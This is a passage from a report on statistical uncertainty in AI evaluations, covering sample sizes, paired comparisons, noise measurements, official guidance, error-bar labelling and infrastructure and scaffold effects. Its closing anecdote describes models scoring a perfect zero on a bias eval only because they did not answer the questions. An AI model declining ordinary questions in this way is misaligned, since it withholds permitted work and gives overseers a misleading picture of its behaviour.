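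Miller concludes that new evals should have at least 1,000 questions. That advice depends on there being no prediction variance, which is realistic only when evaluators can score next-token probabilities. If each model gives one sampled answer per question and has a prediction variance of 1/6, the requirement rises to about 3,900 questions. If each model gives ten answers per question, it is about 1,260.

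When the number of questions is fixed, the evaluator can instead solve the formula for δ, the minimum detectable effect, before collecting any answers. With 198 questions, the same variances and one answer per question, δ is 13.3 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.6. (The paper prints 13.2 and 7.5.) Even unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to 6.6, so this eval cannot reliably detect a 3-point improvement.

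A true difference that is only 70% of the minimum detectable effect still has an even chance of reaching significance. The minimum also varies between pairs of systems, because it depends on how often the two disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of improving systems that answer questions about long videos. Adding evidence to the model's input changed whether the answer was correct on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain from adding evidence was better evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from changing which video frames the model saw, because changing the frames altered more of the answers.

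The variances have to be estimated from earlier runs in which models answered each question several times. σ² is estimated from how much a model's scores vary on the same question, and ω² from how much the gap between the two models' average scores varies across questions. With few answers per question, those averages contain prediction noise, which inflates the estimate of ω². Wang corrects for this by subtracting the leftover prediction variance. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, estimates of the paired data variance from five answers per question had a typical error of 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

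For clustered evals, Miller gives versions of ω² and σ² that include the covariances within clusters, and advises sampling whole clusters for a pilot run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin to the calculated number of questions, because a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the variance.

### Rankings on public leaderboards

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the paired calculation to two public leaderboards. The first set of results covered five small open models on four evals, for 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the eval had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included every gap of 2 points or less and none above 5 points. The second set covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbors in that ranking were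 too small to detect with that power.

This standard is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a z-score of 2.80. Two models were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, an eval of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact version gave 0.054. The eval had about half the questions that the 80% standard requires. Kotawala's count therefore includes some gaps that are significant by an ordinary test.

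Across the 40 comparisons, an unpaired calculation would have required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Miller's sample-size formula is paired, as the covariance in ω² shows, although Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to him. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the answer from a standard unpaired calculator by 1 − ρ. Many calculators report the variance of one group, so the result is half what it should be. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation ρ of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

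Treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters raised the number of undersized gaps from four to six. The fourth-placed model led the fifth by 6.6 points, a gap that seemed to need only 432 questions. With clustering it needed 13,621, because the lead came largely from particular subjects. Fourteen clusters are few for this correction, and the subjects were not a random sample from a larger population. The number of undersized gaps also ranged from five to nine under other groupings, so the result is best read as Kotawala reads it, as a check on how much the rankings depend on the mix of subjects.

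Leaderboards also keep adding models and retesting, which raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking an A/B test after every visitor does. A test that remains valid under continuous checking needed about twice as many questions on MMLU-Pro, which left the benchmark too small to detect five of the nine gaps.

### Measuring the noise in real evals

Miller had to invent values for the correlations and variances. Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured them in a December 2025 paper, since revised. The paper uses millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Wang ran the paired analysis on every pair of models on an eval and plotted the standard errors together. Where models had answered each question more than once, Wang also separated data noise from prediction noise.

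The total noise turned out to be very regular. On a given eval, the paired standard error for two models of similar accuracy is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one of them:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

The unpaired formula would make the standard error of the difference √2 times as large, so the rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' scores. Wang explains the rule by assuming that both models have the same chance of success, u, on each question. If u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall accuracy, most questions are either very easy or very hard for both models. The variance of the difference is then the average of 2u(1 − u), which equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's right-or-wrong scores. This distribution fitted the observed results well.

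With this rule, a reader can judge a published table without the underlying answers. If two models score about 65% on 5,000 questions, the reader can take 0.67 points as the standard error of the gap and require a lead of at least 1.3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, the paper's companion website, lists both standard errors for each eval.

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500 it was about twice as large. This makes averaging repeated answers much more valuable than it looks for a single score, where differences in difficulty between questions put a high floor under the error. Wang shows the effect for two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval:

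| Method | SE of the gap (points) | Gap needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 5.5 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

These are thresholds for statistical significance. If the true difference between two models equals the threshold, the observed difference will reach it only half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be larger, roughly 3 to 6 points in the last row.

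Wang's other example compares two training runs that began from the same model and were tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for a model to fix. One run's curve stayed above the other's throughout. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs, and a paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the z-score to 3.5. An increase of about this size is expected from the measured noise, because data noise was only a sixth as large as prediction noise.

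Many researchers judge such curves by eye, or rerun an eval several times and report the spread of the scores. Both methods reuse the same questions, so they capture prediction noise but omit data noise. Wang imagines two models whose answers to 100 true/false questions never change between runs. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Each model's spread is zero, but a new set of questions could easily reverse their ranking. For generalized accuracy, the spread is an adequate guide only when prediction noise dominates, as it did in the SWE-bench runs. A researcher has to measure both kinds of noise to know whether it does.

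Average scores also don't show how many problems a model could solve with repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, as in formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half. And with enough answers per question, any consistent advantage becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator still has to decide how large an advantage matters.

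Some of the regularities have exceptions. On multiple-choice evals where models do little better than guessing, the noise is closer to what independent answers would produce. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise exceeded prediction noise at a low temperature, but the total stayed about the same. This supports Miller's advice not to change the temperature. Wang measured only evals that score correctness, so the results may not apply to ratings of style or helpfulness. The measurements also omit the correction for clusters. On MGSM, the rule would give a standard error of 0.9 points for the gap between Galleon and Dreadnought, about half the clustered figure of 1.7.

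## Who reports error bars, and what they leave out

### The call for a science of evaluation

Evaluators already had doubts about their tests when Miller's paper appeared. Thirteen months earlier, Anthropic's post *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described problems the company had running popular evals on its own models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice eval covering 57 subjects, changing the answer labels from (A) to (1) or adding a single space could move the score by about 5 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so at a score of 70% the simple formula gives a 95% interval of only ±0.8 points.

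Developers also ran MMLU in different ways. Some showed the model worked examples first or let it reason before answering. Both methods raise scores, so readers could not safely compare two companies' published numbers. Anthropic asked governments to fund research into repeatable evals, and advised them to pay for one good eval rather than ten poorer ones.

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) gave this effort a name. Companies had begun to tie safety decisions to eval results, and Apollo expected that laws might do the same. A company that loses money because an eval blocks a release may challenge the decision in court, and Apollo doubted that current evals could withstand that scrutiny. Apollo compared the field with early aviation, where engineers only began backing safety standards with statistical analysis around 1960.

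Apollo wanted researchers to establish whether an eval measures the right quantity and how far people can trust the result. On trust, it hoped evaluators could one day say that a model exceeds a safety threshold with a p-value below 0.00001. If the threshold is 25% and a model scores 30%, a calculation like Miller's gives about 1,400 independent questions as the number needed to reach that p-value, but the agentic evals that worry Luettgau and colleagues may have only 20 tasks.

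*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies basic statistics to a then-recent paper and warns that many results might not survive scrutiny or replication. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 ICLR post, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but that "adoption is uneven".

### Standards and software

Official guidance now matches much of Miller's advice, though this doesn't prove that he influenced it. NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who run evals. NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the eval covers, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft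 Best Practices* (Smith, 2026).

The draft splits random variation into the same two parts as Miller does. But its guidance draws on an older NIST note about measurement uncertainty, so NIST and Miller could have arrived at the split independently. NIST also warns that an analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which a model performs a task.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for more attention to how answers vary between runs. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails on the same 30% of tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. A business can give the first agent's problem tasks to people, but it can't predict where the second agent will fail. Miller treats this prediction variance as noise to average away, but the business needs to know how large it is.

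The Princeton researchers therefore want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and have evaluators report the variance on each task. They themselves use five runs per task. Five runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, since an agent with a 70% chance of solving a task will solve it all five times about 17% of the time.

In July 2026, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued its own guidance for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers three of Miller's five recommendations:

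- Evaluators should report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent).
- They should have the model attempt each question several times.
- Where possible, they should use power analysis to choose the number of questions.

The guide omits clustered standard errors and paired comparisons. The network excluded interpreting results from its scope, which may explain why paired comparisons are missing. Omitting clustering is harder to justify, because an evaluator could follow the guide on DROP and report an error bar a third of the correct size. The guide's bibliography includes HiBayES and Bean and colleagues' review of evals, but not Miller's paper.

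Another of the network's recommendations widens error bars. It advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions and compute the reported score from the rest. This prevents them from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions. On GPQA-Diamond, scoring only a quarter of the 198 questions, about 50, doubles the standard error from 3.6 points to 7.1 at a score of 50%. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a very large eval can use a smaller share for tuning.

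The July guide builds on AI 800-2 and still cites it as an initial public draft. NIST has meanwhile turned to other kinds of testing. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) invites comments until February 22 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI help improves people's performance.

Miller's direct influence is easier to trace in research papers. Bowyer and colleagues wrote partly to correct his advice, Kotawala discusses his sample-size formula, and Bean and colleagues cite him when they recommend statistical comparisons.

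The network also recommends established software, such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, because evaluators who write their own code are more likely to make mistakes. Inspect's standard scoring tools print a standard error beside the accuracy. To get a clustered standard error, the evaluator has to name the field that identifies each question's group. An evaluator who accepts the default on MGSM will get the unclustered standard error, which is about half the correct size.

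### What developers publish

*Measuring what Matters* found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that qualified. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure describes practice before Miller's advice could have had much effect. It also excludes evals that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers read the same paper, their answers to the review's questions agreed only moderately overall, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

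The share of papers with a complete error bar is probably lower, because the reviewers counted any kind of uncertainty estimate. For example, they approve of how the developers of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reported standard deviations over several runs, but these leave out data variance.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looks at error bars that AI developers and evaluators were publishing around June 2026. Arawjo welcomes their growing use but finds that many are poorly labeled or unlabeled.

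| Organization | What it published | How it labeled the error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Error bars on recent eval results | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Google DeepMind | Accuracy of a mathematics system, plus or minus a margin | Standard error |
| Scale AI | Average scores, plus or minus a margin | No label beside the scores, and "range" on the full leaderboard |
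| Epoch AI | Error bars on an interactive chart | Standard error, but only in two views |
| METR | Error bars on the length of task that models can complete | 95% confidence interval |

As Arawjo points out, readers can't tell from Anthropic's label whether the bar is a standard error or a confidence interval. If "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed, the bar measures only prediction variance and is too narrow for a claim about mathematics or coding in general.

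METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, was the only organization Arawjo found using 95% intervals as error bars. The British and American government institutes have since used them too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) includes a chart of how often models turned a known software vulnerability into a working attack, with error bars that the caption identifies as 95% confidence intervals.

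### Standard errors or 95% intervals?

Arawjo agrees with Miller that developers should report standard errors, but objects to bars of one standard error in charts, where people compare bars by eye. The objection has little bearing on Miller's advice to print standard errors in parentheses, which concerns tables.

The right length for an error bar depends on what the reader wants to compare. The table below covers two models with equal standard errors whose bars just touch. It shows the z-score of the gap between their scores and the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. The last column uses Wang's rule that, on shared questions, the standard error of the gap is about the same as one model's standard error.

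| Length of bar | Models answered separate questions | Models answered the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side | z = 1.4, p = 16% | z = 2.0, p = 5% |
| 95% interval | z = 2.8, p = 0.6% | z = 3.9, p = 0.01% |

When two models answer the same questions, checking whether their one-standard-error bars overlap happens to work roughly like the usual 5% test. Bars showing 95% intervals are far too strict for that comparison, although they are better for showing how uncertain a single score is. The one-standard-error check fails when the printed error ignores clusters or when a reader compares many models at once, and readers can't apply it if the bars are unlabeled. A developer who wants to claim a lead over a rival should publish an interval for the difference, but every example in Arawjo's survey puts the error bar on a single model's result.

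Arawjo also questions whether charts should use error bars at all. In experiments published in 2014, Correll and Gleicher found that people viewing bar charts treated values inside the bar as more likely than values just beyond its end, and treated the limits of an error bar as a sharp cutoff. People drew more accurate conclusions from plots that faded gradually. Arawjo suggests a version for evals in which the 95% interval is solid and the color fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals.

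### Errors outside the formulas

All of Miller's formulas estimate uncertainty from how scores vary within the data. If an evaluator runs every question under the same conditions, those conditions can raise or lower the average without making the scores vary more. The error bar then stays about the same size, however large the effect. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to rerun the eval under different conditions.

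Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes such an experiment on computing resources. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent solves tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the benchmark's developers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped any attempt that went over the recommended amount. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

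Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score barely changed (p = 0.40) because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points. The eval had become easier because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

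A paired comparison would not necessarily remove this effect, because models use resources differently. On one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so the choice of limit can favor one model over another.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose by 1.54 points when agents had up to five times the baseline memory. Anthropic tested this on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it has not measured this. It advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points on agentic evals unless the developers have documented and matched their setups.

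Anthropic adds that ordinary confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points, and that infrastructure differences add to this. Even that range looks too narrow for Terminal-Bench. At a score near 50%, an interval of 2 points either side requires about 2,400 independent answers, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. Getting an interval that narrow would require treating many attempts at each task as separate questions, which understates the uncertainty about accuracy on similar tasks outside the benchmark.

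An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agentic benchmarks, involving 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks models with this formula:

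reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MS²/n_S + σ_e²/(n_T × n_S))

- σ_M² is the variance due to lasting differences between models, which persist across tasks and scaffolds.
- σ_MT² is the variance due to some models being better suited to particular tasks, and n_T is the number of tasks.
- σ_MS² is the variance due to some models being better suited to particular scaffolds, and n_S is the number of scaffolds.
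- σ_e² is the remaining variance.

Reliability is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 if it reflects none. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves σ_MS²/n_S unchanged. A scaffold resembles a cluster in this respect, because an evaluator who uses only one scaffold has a sample of one scaffold, however many tasks the agent attempts.

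Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The 0.153 ceiling implies that the scaffold term was more than five times as large as the lasting differences between models.

The same benchmarks ranked combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Someone choosing a finished product can rely on that ranking, because a good match between model and scaffold is part of what they are buying. For someone who wants to know which model is better in general, that match is noise, and the nine benchmarks' reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

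These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, and the other three had three. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. Their estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The data support the general warning about scaffolds better than they support the exact figure for any one benchmark.

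Evaluators can rank general ability more reliably by spreading their tasks across more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues projected that the same total number of tasks would give a reliability of about 0.44 if drawn from a single benchmark and 0.75 if spread across all nine. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

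That is only 126 tasks, far fewer than the 1,000 questions Miller recommends for a new eval. But Miller wants to detect a 3-point difference between two models on one eval, while Hardy and colleagues want to put a wide range of models in approximate order. Even with all nine benchmarks, the order of many neighboring models remained close to a coin toss.

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. Some of Anthropic's models once scored 0 on BBQ, an eval of social stereotypes where 0 means no bias. The models were not answering the questions at all, but the company was optimistic about its progress until a colleague asked whether they were.
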